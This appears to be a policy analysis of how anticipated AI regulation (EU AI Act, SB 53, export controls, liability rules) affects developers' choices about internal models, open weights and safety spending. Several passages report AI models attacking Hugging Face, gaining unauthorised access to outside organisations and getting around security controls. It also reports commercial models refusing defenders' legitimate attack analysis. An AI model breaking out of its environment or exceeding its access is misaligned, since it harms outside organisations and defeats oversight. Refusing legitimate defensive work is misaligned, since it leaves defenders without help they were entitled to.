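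Developers have often used models internally well before customers could. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in March 2023, and cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. The later lead is shorter, although it is an average and the earlier one describes a single model. If expected rules were making companies withhold models, the lead should have grown as the AI Act's duties approached. Competition for customers is probably the main reason companies do not hold models back for longer, and testing explains most of the delay.

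How much a developer could gain in Europe by withholding a model depends on a legal dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. It also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. According to the preamble, the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that neither affect people's rights nor are essential to a product or service for others. A developer could cite these passages to argue that the Commission has no authority over an unreleased model.

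Pistillo sets out both sides and finds the exemptions narrow. Companies that use a model internally usually build it into a system, such as a coding agent with access to their files and computers. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use, and under its preamble a model counts as placed on the market once its provider integrates it into such a system. On this reading, the exemption for testing ends when staff start using the system for their work, even if no customer sees it. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not those built on its most powerful models.

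The research exemption then depends on what "sole" and "scientific" mean. The Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research but defines neither, so Pistillo borrows definitions from the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under that law, research is scientific when it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented when it serves to develop a product or improve production. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific, while using a model to make the next training run more efficient would not.

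Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has weaknesses. Some purely scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law does not use scale to define research. A developer may also use a method from this year's basic research in next year's product. The Commission's guidance supports a middle position, in which internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. That could cover the unreleased teacher in the distillation example, since the company needed it to make the student it sells, but no court has decided the question.

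### The Commission's first inquiries

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and in a separate incident an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. These incidents gave urgency to the dispute over whether the AI Act covers models that companies keep in-house. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies therefore cannot assume their in-house models fall outside the Act.

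Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the companies. A developer that fails to answer receives a second request and can then face a fine.

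The Commission questioned companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which concerns a company's conduct before release as much as after. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting of the Commission's expert advisers on 9 October about models escaping control and AI that improves itself.

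Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers had questioned this in October, because both incidents happened during tests and the Act exempts testing before release.

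The Commission may have an easier case over models that OpenAI also sold. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack and was on the market by August. The provider of a released model with systemic risk must assess risks from the model's development as well as its use, so the Commission might not need to prove that the Act covers the internal research model. The Commission can also investigate under rules in force since 10 August, which set out how providers must give officials access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, although its power over a model that a company never intends to release depends on the disputed question of whether the Act covers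 internal models.

The maximum fine of 3% would be about $0.86bn for Anthropic, based only on its revenue of $28.6bn for the second and third quarters of 2026. The outcome will also affect what other companies expect. If the Commission establishes that the Act covers internal use, developers will no longer be able to avoid the Act's duties by keeping a model in-house. If the companies win on the research exemption, a developer with a risky model will have a somewhat stronger reason to keep using it internally without releasing it.

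California's SB 53 avoids much of this uncertainty by explicitly covering internal use. A company that withholds a model avoids the public transparency report, but it must still manage the risks of internal use and report on them to the state. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not qualify as a reportable loss of control.

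## How do expected rules affect the choice to publish model weights?

Publishing a model's weights is the most permanent way to act before a rule applies. If a model stays on its developer's computers, a government can order the developer to switch it off. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer. If Anthropic had published the weights, people could have kept running their copies.

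A law passed after a developer publishes model weights can still bind the developer. Legislators could also forbid companies to use the model and order download sites such as Hugging Face to delete the files. That would stop most law-abiding businesses from using the model, but not people with private copies or users in other countries. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had just published the weights of its R1 model. The order did not affect the weights, and Microsoft had already added R1 to its cloud service.

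In the release example, a developer that publishes a model before a ban on publishing permanently avoids nearly all of the ban's burden for that model. This protection becomes less valuable as better models appear. Some open models also need a lot of hardware to run. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its Kimi K3 model. A government can monitor companies with that much hardware more easily than it can monitor people with laptops.

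Developers may also delay publishing weights because they cannot take them back afterward, which was a reason Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025. A developer that is unsure whether a coming law will make it liable for open models has the same reason to wait, since it can still publish later.

### Liability for copies that other people run

Once someone downloads a Llama model, Meta cannot see their prompts or the model's answers, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. It therefore can't detect misuse, suspend the user or repair the copy. If a court later holds publishers responsible for such misuse, Meta will pay for conduct it cannot stop.

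Suppose publishing a model would add $50m to a company's profit, and people who misuse the copies would cause $100m of harm in each of the next three years. After the first year, a liability law makes the company pay 30% of any further harm. If the law covers models published earlier, the company pays $60m over the last two years and loses $10m by publishing. If the law exempts those models, the company pays nothing and has a reason to publish before the law takes effect. A company that kept the same model on its own computers could avoid the $60m by withdrawing it after the first year.

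The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems, has a cut-off date of this kind. It applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but lawyers could argue over whether that exclusion protects a company that gives away weights to attract customers. Manufacturers can generally avoid liability for defects that arose after a product left their control. If someone removes a published model's safeguards and causes harm, the developer would blame the alteration, while the victim would argue that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove.

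Some proposed rules are hard to apply to open weights. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require companies to be able to shut down their models. No company can shut down copies on other people's computers, so the bill could effectively ban open weights unless it covers only copies that the developer controls.

Developers already take some precautions that would help them in court. OpenAI tested how its gpt-oss models behaved after hostile fine-tuning before it published them in August 2025. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training because open weights raise their own concerns. Both companies had reasons for these precautions besides future law, such as their reputations.

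### What European and Chinese rules offer open models

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from writing the technical documentation that other providers must prepare for regulators and for companies that build on their models. These developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, a category that usually includes frontier releases.

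The exemption saves little money. The Future Society estimated that documentation and quality management would cost €360,000 for a very large model, and the exemption removes only part of that work. The saving could matter to a university or a small company, but hardly to a frontier developer.

Some large open models may not qualify as free and open-source. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, requires a separate licence from companies that earn more than $20m a month, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). That requirement probably disqualifies it. The model may also count as a systemic-risk model, because its training may have passed 10²⁵ operations.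 It uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so training would pass that total after about 40 trillion tokens. Alibaba had already trained a model on 36 trillion tokens by 2025.

China's draft export controls favor developers that publish early. In June 2026 Chinese officials began closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the country's best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. A developer that feared the strictest option had a reason to publish that summer, before it could take effect.

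The draft of 16 October was milder. It would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). But it exempts technology already public, and AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A model would therefore be exempt if published before the final list, but might need a simplified licence if published afterwards.

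Only developers that want to publish anyway gain much from this exemption. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that the draft treats access to a service separately. A company can therefore keep its weights secret and still serve foreign customers over the internet.

There is little sign that developers rushed to publish weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 18 August, both during the talks. Neither had released a successor by 17 October, when Lambert wrote that the industry was asking where they had gone. By early December Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Sebastian Raschka ranked as the best open-weight model in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That release came between the draft and the final list, as it would if Moonshot were seeking the exemption.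 But AI developers often release a new version within five months, so the timing is weak evidence of that motive.

### How Meta closed its best models

Meta was for years the most prominent American developer of open-weight models. In July 2024 it said it would withhold from the EU its next multimodal Llama model, which could work with text, images, audio and video. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) attributes the decision to data protection law and not to the AI Act, which the EU was still finalising. A month earlier, regulators had made Meta pause its plan to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta still planned to launch the model in Britain, where data protection law was nearly identical, and to give Europeans a larger text-only model.

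Anyone can copy published weights across a border, so Meta relied partly on its licence to exclude EU users. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the Llama 3.2 terms, which gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models. Hugging Face also carried a notice that Meta had disallowed access from the EU. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeated the exclusion in April 2025, and it covered the whole family because every Llama 4 model was multimodal.

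Jackson (2025), in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, writes that Meta released Llama 4 everywhere except Europe. That was true of the weights, but Europeans could still use products that contained the models. Meta explains that an American company could even have its staff in Europe build such a product and sell it there.

Meta's licence terms would have been a poor way to avoid the AI Act. A developer escapes duties for products that customers build on its model only if it explicitly excludes the EU market, and Meta expressly allowed such products. The terms therefore fit Axios's account that Meta was mainly worried about data protection.

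In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. That month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without publishing the weights. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model distilled from Muse Spark.

On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder, its most capable model, and kept it closed. Three days later it published the weaker Muse Spark Open. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave safety and capabilities as the reasons the company would usually keep its strongest models closed. Constantin also observes that the AI Act's exemption rewards this kind of split, but the exemption is unlikely to have been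 Meta's reason, because it saves at most a few hundred thousand euros and Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify for it.

A better argument that regulation mattered is that closed models make it easier to comply with data protection law, because a company can filter a closed model's answers or change the model after a complaint. Meta had kept its open multimodal models from European developers, but it released Muse Spark, a closed model, in the EU on the same day as its general launch. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the EU release date as 8 April.

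However, Meta could have dealt with a European problem by continuing to exclude Europeans in the licence, without closing its models worldwide. It also seems to no longer need that exclusion. Muse Spark Open is multimodal, yet Lambert lists no European exclusion among its licence restrictions, and the Dutch firm Nebius is one of the companies serving it. The AI Act's heavier duties don't explain the closure either, since they apply to both open and closed frontier models.

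Regulation probably determined who could use Meta's open models in 2024 and 2025, but competition explains much better why Meta closed its best ones. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to give Llama away because selling access to models was not its business. By 2026 Meta was offering developers its Muse models through an API, so publishing the best one would have helped rivals sell the same thing. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Meta first went proprietary to chase Anthropic and OpenAI, then returned to open weights because running costs had surged and businesses wanted more control.

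### Why other developers publish

Other developers mostly give commercial or national reasons for publishing weights. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Altman said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States. That January, days after DeepSeek published R1, he had conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

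DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that publishing openly attracted talented staff and that secrecy gave only a temporary lead. After Moonshot published an earlier Kimi model in 2025, one of its engineers wrote that openness brought the company attention and help from outside developers. Mistral, the French company that published the weights of its Large 4 model in late October 2026, has long told customers that open models let them keep control of their data.

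None of these companies said that it was publishing before a law could stop it. A company would be unlikely to admit that, but the dates do not suggest it either. The American companies faced no known deadline for open weights when they published, and the American and Chinese governments were both encouraging publication. Commey cites the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, which supported open-weight models, and a Chinese plan from the same year that called for open-source communities across borders. Developers may therefore have expected political favour for publishing.

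Some developers still want the rules changed. When Meta launched Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg complained that American developers face restrictions on training data that foreign rivals do not, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer and presses Washington on open-weight AI*. He also opposed banning foreign open models and thought a ban would not work.

### A release that changes the rules although nobody uses the model

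A new model can affect regulation even if nobody adopts it. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) study two parties, Alice and Bob, who each choose an AI model to bargain for them. A regulator sets the bargaining rules, such as the maximum number of rounds and whether the models may exchange messages. It picks the rules that will produce the fairest result once Alice and Bob have each chosen their best model.

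In one example, Alice earns 0.49 and Bob 0.50, and the fairness score is a perfect 1.00. Then Alice releases a new model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules under which neither party wants the new model and fairness is 0.990. But these rules favour Alice, who now earns 0.52 while Bob earns 0.46. She gains from a model that nobody uses, because the regulator had to allow for the possibility that she would use it. Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect.

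Researchers used 80,100 simulated games of bargaining, trading and persuasion among 13 language models to measure how often a regulator changes the rules in response to a new model that nobody then uses. They calculated the outcome for every possible set of available models, then added one model at a time. Many additions helped one party and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model.

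Letting the regulator ban a model made the effect more common. The table shows the effect's share of the cases in which one party gained and the other lost.

| Game and regulator's goal | No power to ban | Power to ban one model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, fairness | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Trading, fairness | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Persuasion, efficiency | 18.3% | 35.7% |

A regulator that can ban models chooses the rules and the ban together, and its best response to a new model may be to ban a different one. The effect eventually becomes rarer as the regulator can ban more models.

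The model assumes a regulator that knows every payoff, correctly predicts both parties' choices and can change the rules freely. Legislatures are slower and know much less. The model's developers do not plan their releases, so the results cannot show that any company would publish model weights to manipulate a regulator. The 13 AI models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the rules govern dealings between two parties, not licences or safety tests.

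The effect applies to any available model, open or closed, but open weights should make it last longer. A regulator could order a company to withdraw a closed model and then restore the old rules, but it can't remove published weights from everyone's computers, so it would have to keep taking their possible use into account.

### When withholding weights delays misuse

Governments that consider restricting open weights usually hope to delay attackers' access to dangerous capabilities. Commey asks whom the restriction would delay. Well-funded attackers may steal a model, copy its abilities by training on its answers, or use a foreign one, options that the small companies and volunteer programmers who defend software often lack. If attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, withholding the weights delays defenders more than attackers.

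Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λt). If *q* is how useful the model is to the group, publication adds this much to what the group can be expected to have by then:

q × e^(−λt)

The table applies this to three cases after one year. The first uses Commey's baseline rates with equal usefulness, and the other two are Commey's counterexamples.

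| Case | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes somewhat faster | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers are faster, and the model is five times as useful to them | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Even in the first case, publication could do more harm than good, because it gives the model's full usefulness to opportunistic attackers who would never have found a substitute. Safeguards may still stop some of them, although Commey assumes that skilled attackers can remove any safeguard from published weights.

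A developer could also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This helps only if the defenders put protections in place before publication and before attackers find a substitute for the model. With Commey's baseline rates, the chance that they do is about 42% with a three-month head start and 72% with a 1.7-year head start. If defenders are slow and attackers are quick, the chance is 11% with a one-year head start.

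Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best for society in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so these figures are not probabilities. With wider ranges, publishing with safeguards only narrowly led permanent control, 33.4% to 32.3%. Commey also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless and that the two groups search independently, although one leak could supply both.

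Nobody has measured how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes. Defenders were delayed in one case, the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. The case does not show how often such refusals happen or how much they slowed the staff down.

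A developer's own interests can lead it to publish or withhold model weights when the opposite would be better for society. If it sells access to its model, it may withhold the weights even when defenders need them. If it wants its model to become an industry standard, it may publish too readily because other people bear most of the harm. An expected liability law would discourage publishing too readily but could make excessive withholding more common, since a developer that withholds a model does not normally have to compensate the defenders who needed it.

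## Does the prospect of regulation raise spending on safety?

A developer that expects a law may spend more on safety to be ready for it, as many power companies seem to have done before the Clean Air Act of 1970. It may also try to make the law seem unnecessary by regulating itself first, as American drug makers seem to have done in 1993 when they held down their prices.

### Doing enough to make a law not worth the fight

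*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies that pollute can prevent a law by cutting pollution voluntarily. The companies first choose how much to cut, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, lobbying by both sides determines how strict the law is. Because campaigning requires people to inform themselves, organise and lobby, the public will settle for voluntary cuts somewhat smaller than those it could win by law.

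A simplified version for AI shows what follows. Suppose a law would make a developer spend $100m a year on safety, and spending $*Z* million is worth 40√*Z* million dollars to the public, so the law would be worth $400m. A campaign costs $80m and succeeds with probability *p*. The public campaigns if

p × (400 − 40√Z) > 80

The developer can prevent the campaign by spending just enough to make the two sides equal:

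Z = (10 − 2/p)²

| Chance that a campaign would succeed | Voluntary spending that prevents it | Average cost of letting it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $64m | $100m |
| 80% | $56m | $80m |
| 50% | $36m | $50m |
| 30% | $11m | $30m |
| 20% | None needed | No campaign |

The theory therefore predicts that voluntary effort rises and falls with the threat of a law. In this example, effort reaches zero when a campaign would still have a one-in-five chance of succeeding.

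Pre-emption can also fail when campaigning is too cheap. If a campaign cost only $20m and had an even chance of success, the developer would have to spend $81m to prevent it. It would do better to spend nothing and accept a 50% chance of the $100m law.

In an earlier version of the paper, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) tested the theory on emissions of 17 toxic chemicals that no law limited. American emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower emissions per dollar of industrial output, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. But the threat of a law may not be the only reason, since companies in those states probably also had customers and employees who cared about pollution. The government also began publishing each company's emissions in 1989,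 which could have embarrassed some companies into reducing them.

The theory assumes that companies cannot reverse their voluntary efforts, for instance because they have built cleaner equipment into a factory. But a frontier developer can rewrite its safety policy in a day, and outsiders can hardly see how well it follows the policy. People who know this have less reason to stop campaigning for a law.

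Each company would also prefer its competitors to do the work of preventing a law. Maxwell and colleagues find that companies can prevent one in more circumstances if they coordinate, and suggest that antitrust law should allow this coordination. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Washington for similar permission in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*.

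### Rules for developers and rules for their customers

Many companies build products on a model they rent from a frontier developer, and both the companies and the developer can pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the price, and the firms decide how much training to add. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the firms money but cost the developer nothing.

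Each firm has a target level of safety, *k*ₘ, that is worth paying for. If the developer trains on *n* examples, this is worth *n*^ρ to the firm, where ρ is less than 1 because general training suits the firm's task less well than its own data would. The firm adds only what is missing:

k = max(0, kₘ − n^ρ)

The total is therefore the larger of the firm's target and the developer's contribution. Suppose the target is 100 and the developer contributes 60, so each firm adds 40. If a law raises the developer's contribution to 80, each firm cuts its own to 20 and the products are no safer. The law may still save money, because the developer does once what every firm would otherwise do separately. It makes the products safer only if it requires more than 100 from the developer. A law that required finished products to exceed 100 would also raise the total, and the developer would not respond by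 doing less.

Without a law, the developer may invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because its work benefits all its customers but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. The competing firms tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, since a safer product takes customers from rivals. Subsidies and fines for accidents both raise investment, but very strict rules can drive the developer out of the market or make firms give up the model.

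Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. Its results apply much better to a chatbot's bad advice than to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because a customer such as a travel agency will not pay to prevent damage to strangers. The model also assumes the rules are already in force. A developer that merely expected a rule would have reason to do the safety work early only if adding it later cost more.

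### Did developers' promises follow the threat of law?

The theory's two predictions can be checked against frontier developers' promises since 2023. The table gives the best-fitting explanation for each step.

| Date | Step | Prospect of binding law | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | First safety frameworks | Rising in the US and Europe | Public pressure; conviction at Anthropic |
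| July–August 2025 | Most developers sign the EU code of practice | Duties adopted and about to apply | Law |
| January 2026 | SB 53 makes frameworks compulsory | In force in California | Law |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Weaker in Washington, stronger in some states | Competition |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Bills in Congress, but a president opposed to new rules | Public pressure |
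| October–November 2026 | Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Rising; EU inquiries under way | Public pressure and conviction |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic delays a training run | Rising | Conviction, at a moderate cost |

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, when 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish such frameworks. During the same period, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, the EU completed the AI Act and California debated SB 1047. Companies' safety efforts increased with the threat of regulation, as the theory predicts, but ChatGPT had also made the public much more worried about AI, which would have encouraged both laws and company promises.

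In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei offers another explanation for why companies copied one another. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that the companies then become more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

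The year 2025 is a better test, because American regulation became less likely while concern about AI persisted. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January. In April OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That fits the theory that the prospect of regulation raises spending on safety, although competition explains it equally well.

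On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its strictest safeguards yet against helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It said it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them under its own policy. The prospect of regulation does not explain the decision. On the same day, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and under European law a model released in May 2025 had until August 2027 to comply.

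### The European code and the Californian framework

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

The Commission offered signatories of the EU code leniency until enforcement began in August 2026. *What a grace period for AI companies means under the EU code* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission first denied this, but that internal documents and private meetings showed officials intended the leniency as an incentive to sign. Bertuzzi thinks it may have helped persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to sign. Companies have joined voluntary programmes for similar reasons before. Innes and Sam (2008) describe how American companies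 could cut pollution voluntarily in the hope of fewer inspections.

The Commission could not fine anyone during that year, so the leniency was probably worth less to the companies than good relations with the regulator afterwards. In either case, they were deciding how to comply with a law that had already passed.

SB 53 then made a voluntary practice mandatory. In response, Anthropic kept two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and similar laws, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy describes what it thinks developers should do beyond those laws. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as competition intensified.

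The statute does little more than that. A large developer must follow its published framework, but can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its own promises, the company also has a reason to make them vaguer.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to pause training if it could not make sufficiently dangerous models safe. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to do so unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

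The threat of federal law had receded, since President Trump had issued his order against state AI laws two months earlier. But New York had just adopted the RAISE Act and SB 53 had just taken effect, so the overall threat of regulation had not clearly fallen. Competition explains more directly why Anthropic dropped the promise. If one company pauses and its rivals do not, it falls behind and the dangerous models arrive anyway. A law that bound every company would remove that problem, so weaker prospects for federal law could have led Anthropic to drop the promise even if the promise was never meant to pre-empt a law.

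After the Hugging Face attack, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem: each company might prefer a general slowdown but fears being the only one to slow down. That July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

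### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and appoint independent board members to oversee the results. The accord creates no legal duties but allows for the measures to become law later. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

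The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, so public alarm best explains its timing. The companies may also have hoped to prevent stricter rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

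However, the theory of pre-emption assumes that the government threatens to regulate, and here the president himself opposed new rules. The model in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) fits better. It treats agreements between governments and companies as potentially weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out stronger ones. If that is what happened here, the accord shows how little binding law the administration was willing to pass, and companies could sign it without spending much more on safety.

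### Letting outsiders in

Outside assessors could give the accord's promises more substance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. His reasons were the growing use of AI to build better AI and the Hugging Face attack. On the same day, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his call for slower development, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026).

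In October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

The law may have contributed. Constantin points out that the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them against attack, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Less than three weeks before Amodei's essay, the Commission had asked developers how much access they gave outside evaluators. But the Act does not require companies to give evaluators desks, laptops and the same access as employees, and the Commission could have accepted much less.

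This access matters for pre-emptive self-regulation because the public cannot reward safety work it cannot see. A developer would want outsiders who can credibly confirm its work, whether it hoped to avoid a law or sincerely wanted its rivals to follow its example. Amodei called on governments to make the other developers do the same.

### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial because American frontier companies were rarely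 more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

Anthropic saves little by postponing a run because its computing contracts set a minimum bill, which comes to about $8bn over six weeks. The delay wasted only part of that, but the cost was still large enough to need an explanation.

Waiting for a law is not a good explanation for Anthropic's delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that the delay would end around the time the new Congress met. But Congress is very unlikely to settle the rules for frontier models in its first few weeks, so Anthropic would learn little by January about what the law will allow.

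Pre-emption does not fit well either, because a company trying to avoid regulation would not ask for stricter laws, as Amodei did in the same essay. He wants compulsory testing, a government power to block dangerous training runs, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and freedom for states to go further. A company might ask for rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, but the proposed waiting period is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, so it would constrain Anthropic too.

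Other factors probably made Anthropic's decision to delay training easier. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security controls (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), so Anthropic risked falling less far behind. The Commission had been asking developers how they protect their models from theft, one of the things Anthropic said it would improve. Anthropic also expected to reach its own threshold for AI-accelerated research soon. Existing law or company policy may therefore have required some of the work.

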